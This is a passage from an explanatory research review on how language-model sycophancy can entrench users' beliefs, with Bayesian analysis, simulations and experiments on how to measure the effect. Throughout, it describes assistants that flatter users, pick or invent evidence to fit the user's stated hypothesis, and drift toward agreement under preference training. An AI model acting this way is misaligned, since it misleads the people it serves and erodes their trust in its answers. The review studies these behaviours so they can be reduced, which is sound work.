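# How language models entrench users' beliefs, and how to reduce the effect and test the reduction

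## What entrenchment is and what would count as reducing it

Large language models generate text, and most people know them as chatbots that answer questions, give advice and discuss whatever the user brings up. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, put the number of weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT at 900 million by February 2026. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and many researchers worry that users become more confident in their opinions than they have reason to be, an effect called belief entrenchment. Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary chatbots cause it and how developers could train a model to cause less of it.

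Suppose a parent thinks it 70 per cent likely that a later start to the school day improves teenagers' exam results. After discussing it with an assistant for ten minutes, she thinks it 85 per cent likely. We can't tell from these two numbers alone whether the conversation entrenched her belief. We would also want to know what was said, whether later starts do improve results, and how likely she would have thought it after ten minutes without the assistant.

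Entrenchment happens when a conversation strengthens a user's existing belief, or makes the user respond less to later evidence, and the evidence in the conversation does not warrant the change. This definition is hard to apply mainly because it requires judging what the conversation caused and what the evidence warrants.

### What the evidence warrants

A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the parent's credence rose from 0.70 to 0.85. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains credence through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.70 should find it acceptable to pay $70 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. A person who hates gambling might still refuse that bet, and experimenters often just ask for a number between 0 and 100.

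How far a credence ought to move depends on the evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, write it in one line:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In one of Orloff and Bloom's examples, a medical test is positive for 99 per cent of people who have a disease and 2 per cent of people who don't, so a positive result has a Bayes factor of about 50.

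The parent's odds rose from 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, to 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, which is about 2.4 times as high. Her new credence is therefore correct if the conversation gave her evidence with a Bayes factor of about 2.4, meaning evidence about 2.4 times as likely if later starts help as if they don't. One decent study she had never heard of could be enough. If the assistant only restated her own reasons in better prose, the Bayes factor was 1 and her credence should have stayed at 0.70.

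How the assistant chose its evidence matters as much as whether the evidence is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and guesses that the rule behind them is "increases by two". The real rule is "all three numbers are even". An assistant that picks examples to suit the guess offers 8-10-12, which obeys the real rule. It would have offered 8-10-12 whether the guess was right or wrong, so the example has a Bayes factor of 1, meaning it is not evidence for or against the guess. But a player who assumes the example was drawn at random from all the sequences that obey the real rule will count it as support. The paper proves that an otherwise perfectly rational reasoner who makes this mistake grows increasingly certain of the guess and gets no closer to the truth. Similarly,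 because the parent sounded keen, an assistant could describe four real studies and omit three that found nothing, which would entrench her belief without any false statements.

In practice, nobody can determine a Bayes factor just by reading a chat, and two well-informed readers would probably give different estimates. Philosophers also disagree about which credences a person may reasonably start from. That disagreement doesn't affect the definition of entrenchment, which concerns the parent's move from 0.70 and not whether 0.70 was reasonable.

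The truth of a claim can't stand in for the missing Bayes factor when there is only one person and one claim. If later starts do improve results, the parent is now closer to the truth, but flattery could have moved her there as easily as evidence. Truth is more useful over many claims. If users leave their conversations with a credence of 0.85 in each of a hundred different claims, and only seventy of the claims are true, the conversations made them more confident without adding to their knowledge.

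*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same difficulty with single cases and uses a property of rational belief that can be checked without knowing which claims are true. A rational person can't predict which way she will change her mind, because if she could, she should have changed it already. Suppose many users each give a different claim a probability of 0.70. Two thirds of them might see favourable evidence and rise to 0.85 while the other third see unfavourable evidence and fall to 0.40, and the average would still be 0.70. If nearly all of them rise to 0.85, something besides evidence is probably raising their confidence. He and colleagues define belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update towards existing leanings regardless of evidence, and they tested for it in the reasoning of language models, not in the beliefs of users. The idea also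 applies to people, but if users start out too cautious about claims that are mostly true, honest evidence will predictably raise their confidence too.

### A weaker response to later evidence

A conversation can also entrench the parent's belief without changing their credence in it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes entrenchment as beliefs becoming harder to change in the face of contradictory evidence.

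Say that her credence is 0.70 both before and after the conversation. A week later she reads a good study whose result is four times as likely if later starts make no difference as if they do. Bayes' rule would take her odds from 2.33 to 0.58, a credence of about 0.37, but she drops only to 0.60, giving the study far less weight than she should. A researcher who asked for her credence just before and just after the chat would have recorded no change and missed the effect.

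The final figure alone would also mislead. If the conversation had raised her confidence to 0.85 and she had then given the study its full weight, she would have ended at 0.59, almost the same as 0.60. But the conversation would have inflated her belief while leaving her open to correction, whereas in the 0.60 case it made her resistant. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know how confident she was just before she saw the new evidence.

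A smaller response to new evidence can also be warranted. If the assistant had correctly explained that studies of this kind tend not to separate the effect of later start times from the effect of richer schools, the parent would be right to discount the next one.

### What would have happened anyway

The parent might have moved to 0.80 after ten minutes of thinking about school timetables without the chatbot. Or her belief might not have changed, and she put the slider in a slightly different place the second time. If we only compare her two answers, we would wrongly attribute either change to the chatbot.

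A control group solves this problem. Its members state their credence, spend some time without a chatbot, and state it again. Participants are assigned to the groups at random, because people who choose to chat may differ from the others in age, politics or how readily they change their minds. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those nobody thought to record. If the people who chat move 0.15 further in the direction they already leaned, and the control group moves 0.10, the conversation accounts for 0.05 of the shift.

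That 0.05 is an average, and no experiment can show what this parent would have thought without the chat, because she did have the chat. Claims about entrenchment are therefore about groups of users, even when a single transcript seems like vivid evidence.

### Effects that resemble entrenchment

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour the user's stated or implied view. It is a property of replies, so researchers can measure it without human users. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) had language models write prompts about the same factual claims in sceptical, neutral and credulous tones, discarded any that introduced new evidence, and measured how closely the answers followed the tone. A score of 20 means that the belief a model expresses moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In ordinary conversation, the current flagship models scored from roughly zero, for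 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 28, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines agreement as sycophantic when it compromises accuracy or independent reasoning, or displaces a correction that the user needed. Warmth or honest agreement alone doesn't qualify.

Neither work measures what the user goes on to believe. Imagine that the assistant praises the parent's idea and gives her four arguments for it and one against. She already knew the four arguments in favor but not the one against, so her confidence drops to 0.60. The reply was sycophantic, but it weakened her belief. An even-handed answer can also strengthen a belief, if the user takes in only the half she likes.

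Entrenchment also differs from persuasion towards a view that the model holds or has been told to argue for. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments that randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The dialogues in *Just the Facts* (2026) were designed to lower belief in conspiracy theories. In neither case did the direction of the push depend on which way the user already leaned, as it does with entrenchment. For example, if a second parent starts at 0.30, an assistant that favours later starts might move the two parents to 0.85 and 0.50, while an assistant that entrenches would move them to 0.85 and 0.15.

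Some strengthening of belief is justified, and a remedy should leave it alone. Botas and his co-authors give the example of a patient who changes her belief when a doctor presents a diagnosis. Nobody should call that sycophancy, because the diagnosis is evidence. Similarly, if the assistant tells the parent about a well-run trial in forty schools and she moves from 0.70 to 0.85, she has learned something, and a model that kept her at 0.70 would have served her worse.

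Polarisation is the distance between groups, which Conlon and Schwardmann define as the gap between the average choices of people who initially lean one way and people who initially lean the other. When the two parents go from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.85 and 0.15, the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.70, which is the pattern entrenchment would produce. But if every parent in a town starts at 0.70 and flattery moves them all to 0.85, the conversations have entrenched the parents' beliefs without polarising them. A gap can also widen for good reasons, for instance when only one side has seen a sound new study.

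### The order of the work

Reducing entrenchment involves measuring the effect, establishing a baseline for how the unmodified model affects its users, changing the model, and testing whether the change worked. Measurement must come first because every later claim depends on it, and it requires more than recording the shift in credence between two ratings.

Changing the model usually means training it further. Developers already train assistants on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and developers adjust the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. This training may partly explain why assistants agree with users so much. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark paper, summarises an analysis of roughly 15,000 such comparisons, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen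 by about 6 per cent. The same training method could in principle reward something other than agreement.

Before trying to reduce entrenchment, researchers need to compare the assistant with a baseline of no chat, because a sycophantic assistant doesn't necessarily entrench beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows why. Its 1,500 participants each worked through ten of thirty decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and said which way they were leaning before each one. They were then randomly assigned no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with an assistant instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary assistant was sycophantic too, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet it pulled people away from their initial leanings and narrowed the gap between the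 two sides by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3 per cent had expected the gap to widen.

The more sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap less, and its effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of no chat. If a developer had compared only the two chatbots, without a no-chat group, the ordinary assistant would have looked like a successful treatment for entrenchment, although nobody had modified it. Comparing a trained model only with no chat has a different problem. If the trained model's users show no entrenchment, the training may have prevented it, or the unmodified model's users may not have shown any either.

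One experiment doesn't settle the baseline for every setting, so a developer has to establish it on the kind of conversation that the training is meant to improve. Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices, not credences. In Batista and Griffiths' guessing game, an ordinary chatbot inflated players' confidence about as much as one explicitly instructed to be sycophantic, but the study had no control group that didn't talk to a chatbot.

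The baseline also determines what counts as an improvement. If the unmodified model strengthens beliefs more than its evidence warrants, a reduction means bringing that excess closer to zero while users still respond to good evidence, including evidence for their own side. If the unmodified model already draws people away from their leanings, further training in the same direction could make things worse. An assistant that argued against every belief would strengthen beliefs very little, but it would also talk the parent out of a belief that the forty-school trial had given her good reason to hold.

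## How a conversation strengthens what a user already believes

A parent who thinks later school starts improve exam results will probably ask the assistant why later starts help, rather than whether they do. The assistant replies with reasons and studies that fit the question, and she treats them as independent evidence. She is then more confident when she asks her next question, and the cycle repeats.

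### Questions built around a hypothesis

People tend to check an idea by looking for cases they would expect to find if it were true, which psychologists call a positive test strategy. Batista and Griffiths point out that this is often sensible. When the thing someone is looking for is rare, positive tests are close to the most informative ones. They mislead when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth, because every positive test then succeeds. For example, if the true rule is "even numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that increase by two", every sequence that fits the guess also fits the rule.

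Even with search engines, people could get results that favored their beliefs because of how they worded a query. Batista and Griffiths cite Leung and Urminsky (2025), who found that people often search for something like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would serve them better, and don't notice that their wording is biased. But a search engine can only return existing pages, while a language model writes new text for each question. A chatbot will probably say yes to someone who asks whether films are getting longer, and also to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

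### Evidence sampled to fit the hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths turn the rest of the cycle into a calculation. Write p(h) for the user's credence in a hypothesis h, and p(d | h) for the probability of seeing a piece of evidence d if h is true. After she sees d, Bayes' rule gives her a new credence:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / m(d)

Here m(d) is how likely she thought d was before she saw it, and it equals the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all the hypotheses she considers.

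She is right to use this formula if d comes from the world. A sycophantic assistant draws d from p(d | h*) instead, where h* is the hypothesis she has stated, so it picks evidence as if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she still uses the formula to update.

Suppose the parent gives a credence of 0.60 to hypothesis A, that later starts help, and 0.40 to hypothesis B, that they don't. A study comes out positive with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. A positive study raises her credence in A to 0.86, and a negative one lowers it to 0.27. An assistant that picks studies as if A were true shows her a positive one 80 per cent of the time, so her expected credence in A after one reply is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 0.74. Her expected credence is the same whether or not later starts help, because that doesn't affect what the assistant shows her. If B is true, an honest source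 shows her a positive study only 20 per cent of the time, and her expected credence in A falls to 0.39.

| Source of the study | Expected credence in A if A is true | Expected credence in A if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Honest source | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Assistant that samples to fit A | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Assistant that samples to fit B | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Suppose many users share the parent's credences, and 60 per cent of them tell the assistant that they suspect A while 40 per cent say B. The A group's average credence in A rises from 0.60 to 0.74. The B group's falls from 0.60 to 0.39, so its credence in B rises from 0.40 to 0.61. The average credence in A across all users is still 0.60 (0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.39), but both groups have become surer of the hypothesis they stated.

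Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any number of hypotheses. If users state each hypothesis as often as their credence in it suggests, the evidence d reaches them with an overall frequency of m(d). Averaging the new credence over all possible evidence therefore brings in a second m(d), which cancels the one in Bayes' rule:

sum over d of m(d) × p(d | h) × p(h) / m(d) = p(h)

The last step works because the probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1. The result depends on users stating hypotheses in proportion to their credences. If everyone with a credence of 0.60 in A told the assistant that they suspected A, their average credence in A would rise to 0.74.

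The effect compounds for an individual. As evidence accumulates, Bayes' rule shifts belief toward the hypothesis that best predicts it. That is the hypothesis closest to the truth when the evidence comes from the world, but it is h* when the evidence is drawn from p(d | h*). If the parent sticks with A, five typical sycophantic replies would contain four positive studies and one negative one, raising her belief in A from 0.60 to 0.99. If B is true, five typical replies from an honest source would lower it from 0.60 to 0.02.

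### A hundred rounds with a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, made the degree of sycophancy adjustable and simulated long conversations. They wanted to explain why some people become certain of outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot for weeks, and whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe and starts with a credence of 0.50. In the simulation vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

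1. The user states an opinion, which the simulation draws at random in proportion to her credence.
2. The chatbot privately sees two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it gives whichever report would most raise her credence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
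4. The user applies Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

For each value of π, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), this almost never happened. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about vaccines and the user's first stated opinion determines what she ends up believing. A chatbot that invented facts without regard to the user's opinion also misled users, but less often at every value of π above zero.

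Banning false statements helps, but it doesn't remove the effect, because a chatbot can still choose which true fact to report. Suppose a user in the model says that vaccines are dangerous. At least one of the two facts points towards danger 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so a chatbot that always reports the most agreeable true fact will support her false belief that often. This is slightly more often than an honest chatbot would support it if vaccines really were dangerous (60 per cent). When she says that vaccines are safe, the same chatbot gives her a fact in favour of safety 84 per cent of the time, so most users in the model still end up right. Users are at risk if their credence in safety drops below about 0.29, because their beliefs then drift towards danger on average.

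Chandra and colleagues also tested the effect of warning the user. The warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but has to infer how often it is sycophantic (π) while also working out whether vaccines are safe. Spiralling became much rarer, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A moderately sycophantic chatbot still provides real information, so the user would be wrong to ignore it, but an unlucky run of replies can mislead her. The rate of spiralling declined from π = 0.6 because near-constant agreement is easy to detect.

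If a warned user's initial uncertainty about π matches how much chatbots really vary, probability theory implies that she will reach 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred. That may still be a lot of people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people. Combining the warning with a ban on falsehoods didn't eliminate spiralling either. A sycophantic chatbot restricted to facts was even more effective at misleading the warned user than one that could invent them, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

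These results depend on strong assumptions, and no human took part. The simulated user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot for a hundred rounds. Each reply also counts as a new fact of known strength, whereas a real chatbot would soon repeat itself. We also don't know a realistic value of π. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 per cent, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025) on mathematical and medical questions, but those tests measured how often a model gives way when a user disputes its answer, not how often it selects evidence to please her. The most important assumption is that the user takes selected evidence for a random sample. A user who gave no weight to agreeable replies wouldn't change her belief at all, and real users presumably fall between the two.

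### Why assistants favour the user's side

Training on human preferences is the usual explanation for sycophancy, and it can turn a small preference for agreement into a large effect. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to an equally good one that disagrees in 53 of 100 comparisons. A standard reward model will then score the agreeing answer 0.12 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 53/47. In an idealised version of this training, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of e^(0.12/β), where β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the factor is 3.3, and a model that agreed half the time before training will agree 77 per cent of the time afterwards.

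*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence that people prefer agreement. It described pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in terms of 23 features, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. This shows that the preference exists in the data, but not that training on the data causes sycophancy. The evidence that such training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has this effect is mostly observational, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

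In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

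The update had done well in tests before release, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. User approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, since a model that flatters people will score well on it. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

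More recent work suggests that human preferences are a weaker cause of models' agreement with users than the simple story implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded 41,783 exchanges from three datasets of human preferences. The preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one more often than the reverse, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral claims, though, people voting on Chatbot Arena favoured validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Even if people prefer agreement only when it is warranted, a model trained on their preferences may learn that agreement in general earns reward.

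Developers also use language models as judges, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how the judges' instructions affect the model being trained. A small Llama model showed about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement when the grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

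Language models defer somewhat to claims in a prompt even before any preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of small open models, from the raw pretrained model to the released assistant. Every pretrained model shifted towards an answer when the prompt contained someone's claim that it was correct, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The pretrained models largely did not drop a correct answer just because the user objected, but every version that had gone through further training showed this behavior. Better preference data might therefore stop an assistant from giving in when a user objects, without stopping it from deferring to a belief built into the user's first question.

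### Long conversations and stored profiles

An assistant with a long history or a memory feature can infer the user's hypothesis even when she doesn't state it. If a stored profile records that the parent favours later starts, her belief is part of the context for every new conversation on the subject.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how a user's past conversations affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 US college students used GPT-4.1 Mini, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. With no history, the share of sycophantic replies ranged from 30 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 per cent for GPT-4.1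 Mini. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's conversations raised that share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. For GPT-5.1, neither the profiles nor the conversations made a significant difference.

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of their effect. The full conversations added only 12, 2 and 4 points for the same three models. Llama 4 Scout, however, rose 25 points with the conversations and did not change significantly with the profiles. It also became 15 points more sycophantic after long synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, so length alone seems to increase sycophancy in some models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, found that long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered inappropriate agreement across 14 models, while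 a matching user profile placed just before the question raised it by about 7 points.

Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate how closely the model's explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model the conversation history made no difference on average, but its explanations came closer to a student's views when it had correctly inferred them. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* warns that such mirroring can create echo chambers. That is plausible, but the study did not test whether the students' beliefs changed.

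A model's own stated positions can also change as a conversation grows. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated positions before and after various tasks. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases. Grok 4's shifted in 27.2 per cent of cases after it read long political texts, while GPT-5's shifted in only 1.7 per cent when it did its own research on political topics. If a user's arguments affect a model as much as another model's do, an assistant that disagreed with the parent at first could agree with her by evening, and she might count this as a second opinion in her favour. However, the debate partners were explicitly trying to persuade, which most users aren't.

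### A loop across model generations

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the same double counting could happen to a whole population over years. Models learn opinions from human data and repeat them to users, whose strengthened opinions then become training data for the next model. This could end in what the paper calls lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent.

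In the paper's mathematical version, a group of users and one model try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking noisy but honest measurements, and also listens to the model, which averages what the users believe. Users take the model's estimate for independent information, although it partly consists of their own earlier views. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a false value if

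number of users × model's trust in each user × users' trust in the model > 1

Trust here is the fraction of another party's claimed precision that someone accepts. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to meet the condition. A billion users don't automatically meet it, because people and models give each individual less weight as the group grows.

The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a GPT model. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5-turbo conversations. An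 analysis that followed the most active 1 per cent of users found lower diversity after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

The drops could have other explanations. People may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to another, or something else may have changed around the same dates. A new version also differs from the old one in more than its newer human data, so a drop after an update doesn't show that the loop caused it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occur, and call the evidence early-stage.

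It is also unclear whether a fall in diversity would be evidence of entrenchment. A user can write about fewer subjects without becoming surer of anything. And if a population converges on one belief, everyone who started out leaning the other way has changed their mind. In the paper's simulations, 100 artificial agents with mixed opinions all ended up near the same extreme, so some were persuaded out of their views and only the rest were entrenched.

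### Information the user lacked

Users also learn new things from replies. In the example of the two hypotheses, suppose that later starts don't help, and that the assistant samples only some of its replies to fit the parent's belief and takes the others honestly from the research. Her expected credence after one reply stays at 0.60 if exactly 60 per cent of replies are sycophantic. At 55 per cent it falls slightly, so an assistant can flatter her in most of its replies and still, on average, weaken her mistaken belief.

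New information will move people most when they have heard only their own side, like the parent who already knew the four arguments for her idea but not the one against it. This could be why the ordinary assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment drew people away from their leanings even though it favoured those leanings. Qiu and colleagues also list forces that work against lock-in, such as users checking facts and models gaining abilities that don't come from human opinion.

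The calculations in this section can't show which force is stronger in practice. That depends on how much of a reply is new to the user and how much she discounts an assistant that keeps agreeing with her. Researchers can find out only by measuring how people's beliefs change.

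## Measuring entrenchment in people

The most direct way to measure how a conversation affects a belief is to ask people for their credence before and after the conversation. The researcher then has to decide how to calculate entrenchment from the two numbers, and what else to ask.

### Signed shift

The signed shift is the change in credence, counted as positive when it moves further towards the user's initial leaning. On a scale from 0 to 100, a parent who goes from 70 to 85 has a signed shift of +15, and so does a sceptical parent who goes from 30 to 15. A parent who goes from 30 to 50 has a signed shift of −20. Some researchers use the opposite sign, including Geng and colleagues, who tracked language models' stated positions on a similar scale.

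The average signed shift can make ordinary persuasion look like entrenchment if most participants start on the same side. Suppose an assistant moves everyone 10 points towards later school starts, and 80 of 100 participants already favour them. The average signed shift is +6, even though the assistant moved both sides equally and in the same direction. The average would be zero if equal numbers had started on each side.

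Equal shifts in points also don't reflect equal amounts of evidence. Going from 50 to 60 takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 1.5, while going from 89 to 99 takes a factor of about 12. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring shifts in log odds (the logarithm of the odds), because a given Bayes factor always changes them by the same amount. But log odds are infinite at 0 and 100, so researchers have to replace those answers with values such as 0.5 and 99.5, and the choice of values is arbitrary.

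Some participants never give a final rating of their confidence (about 8 per cent in Batista and Griffiths' guessing game). If people who found the chatbot unconvincing are more likely to leave early, the average for those who remain will overstate its effect.

### Switching sides

A simpler outcome is whether people change sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 US adults rate 24 claims each, half factual and half matters of opinion, before and after reading a single AI-written response. The researchers recorded a belief switch when a participant's rating crossed 50, and defined belief shift as the number of points the rating moved towards the AI's stance. If the AI argues against later starts and the parent goes from 70 to 55, she hasn't switched, and her belief shift is +15. Her signed shift is −15, because signed shift measures movement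 towards her own leaning, not the AI's.

Participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0 per cent of cases. In another 28.7 per cent they strengthened a belief that the AI supported, and in 9.0 per cent they weakened a belief that it opposed but didn't give it up. A researcher who counted only switches would have missed both kinds of change, along with part of the effect of the AI's tone. Highly confident responses moved beliefs 3.4 points further towards the AI's stance than hesitant ones did, but they didn't significantly increase switching. Moderately confident responses were the most persuasive on both measures. Someone whose belief becomes entrenched stays on the same side, so switch rates can show entrenchment only indirectly, when fewer people switch than otherwise would have.

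The 28.7 per cent isn't an estimate of entrenchment. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so participants who became surer of them had good reason to. The study also had no group that rated the claims twice without seeing a response. In 19.3 per cent of cases participants moved away from the AI's stance, but this fell to 12.2 per cent when the researchers used the stance participants thought the AI had taken. Signed shift avoids this source of error because it depends only on which side the user favoured.

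### Certainty and extremity

Credence shows how certain someone is about a yes-or-no claim, but for a decision such as how much money to invest, you have to ask about certainty separately. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how certain they were that their best choice lay within a narrow range around the one they had made, for example 10 cents either way. Chatting with the ordinary assistant raised this certainty by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others, even though it drew the two sides' choices closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, so part of their added certainty there probably came from learning something.

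The same participants rated how certain they were that the best choice lay above or below a fixed threshold. This rating is closer to a credence in their original leaning. The ordinary assistant did not significantly change the gap between the two sides in this rating. Researchers who want to detect entrenchment should therefore ask how sure people are of the side they started on, because people can be very sure of a final answer they reached by changing their minds.

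Many questions that people discuss with chatbots have no factual answer, such as whether schools ought to start later. Researchers can ask for an attitude on these questions, from 0 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement. It is better to calculate a signed shift for attitudes too, rather than a change in extremity, which is the distance from 50. If a parent goes from 70 to 10, her extremity rises from 20 to 40 even though she has abandoned her view. Researchers also can't use Bayes' rule to work out how far an attitude about values should move, so comparison with other groups is the only standard.

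Even for factual claims, more extreme ratings aren't necessarily a bad sign. In the factual half of Wu and colleagues' experiment, ratings clustered more at the ends of the scale after participants read the AI's response, but the share on the correct side also rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent.

### The gap between the two sides

Researchers can also compare the average final choices of people who lean in opposite directions, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, without asking anyone for a number before the chat. Among people who leaned towards a higher number, those who talked to the ordinary assistant chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than those who didn't. Among people who leaned towards a lower number, those who talked to it chose 0.103 standard deviations higher. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed by 0.216 standard deviations. Reporting the two shifts separately shows that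 both sides moved, since a gap can also narrow when only one side does.

A push in one direction largely cancels out of this measure. If an assistant that favours later starts moves two parents from 70 and 30 to 85 and 50, the gap shrinks from 40 to 35, although the first parent is surer than before. The measure only works when there are people on both sides, so it can't be used for a belief that nearly every participant shares. It also makes no distinction between someone who barely leans one way and someone who is convinced. This may matter little in practice, because leanings predicted choices well in the no-chat group. Those who leaned towards a higher number chose higher on average in all 30 tasks, and the difference was significant in 29.

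### Response to new evidence

None of these measures can show whether a belief has become harder to change. To test for that, researchers can show all participants the same new evidence after the conversation and ask for their credence a third time. The experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* similarly collected ratings before the chat, straight after it and again after a debriefing. A debriefing also tells people about the experiment, so showing them a new study on the topic instead would be a cleaner test.

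The size of the response in points can be misleading. A study result that is four times as likely if later starts make no difference should lower one parent's credence of 70 by 33 points and another's credence of 85 by 26. Both parents gave the evidence full weight, but the second seems more resistant when the change is measured in points. Dividing the change in log odds by the logarithm of the Bayes factor corrects for this, and both parents then score 1. A parent who drops only from 70 to 60 scores 0.32, which means she gave the study about a third of the weight it deserved.

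People rarely score 1 even if they haven't talked to a chatbot. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested 500 people with 16 strengths of evidence in an abstract guessing task. Participants overreacted to evidence with a Bayes factor below about 1.8 and underreacted to stronger evidence. The paper's fitted curve implies that people typically treat a factor of 4 as about 3, a score of 0.81. The right comparison for the parent's 0.32 is therefore the no-chat group's average score in the same study.

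Half of the participants should see evidence for the claim and half should see evidence against it, to help distinguish entrenchment from fatigue. A long chat might tire people and weaken their response to both kinds of evidence, while entrenchment should mainly weaken their response to evidence against their own side. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), which studies how narratives shape beliefs, displays such results usefully by plotting each belief after a new signal against the belief before it, separately for supporting, opposing and uninformative signals. Points on the diagonal represent people whose beliefs didn't change, and the uninformative signals show how much ratings change when there is nothing to learn.

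A weak response can also be warranted if the assistant had pointed out a real flaw in such studies or already described this one. Researchers need to check the transcripts for both.

### Paying for honest answers

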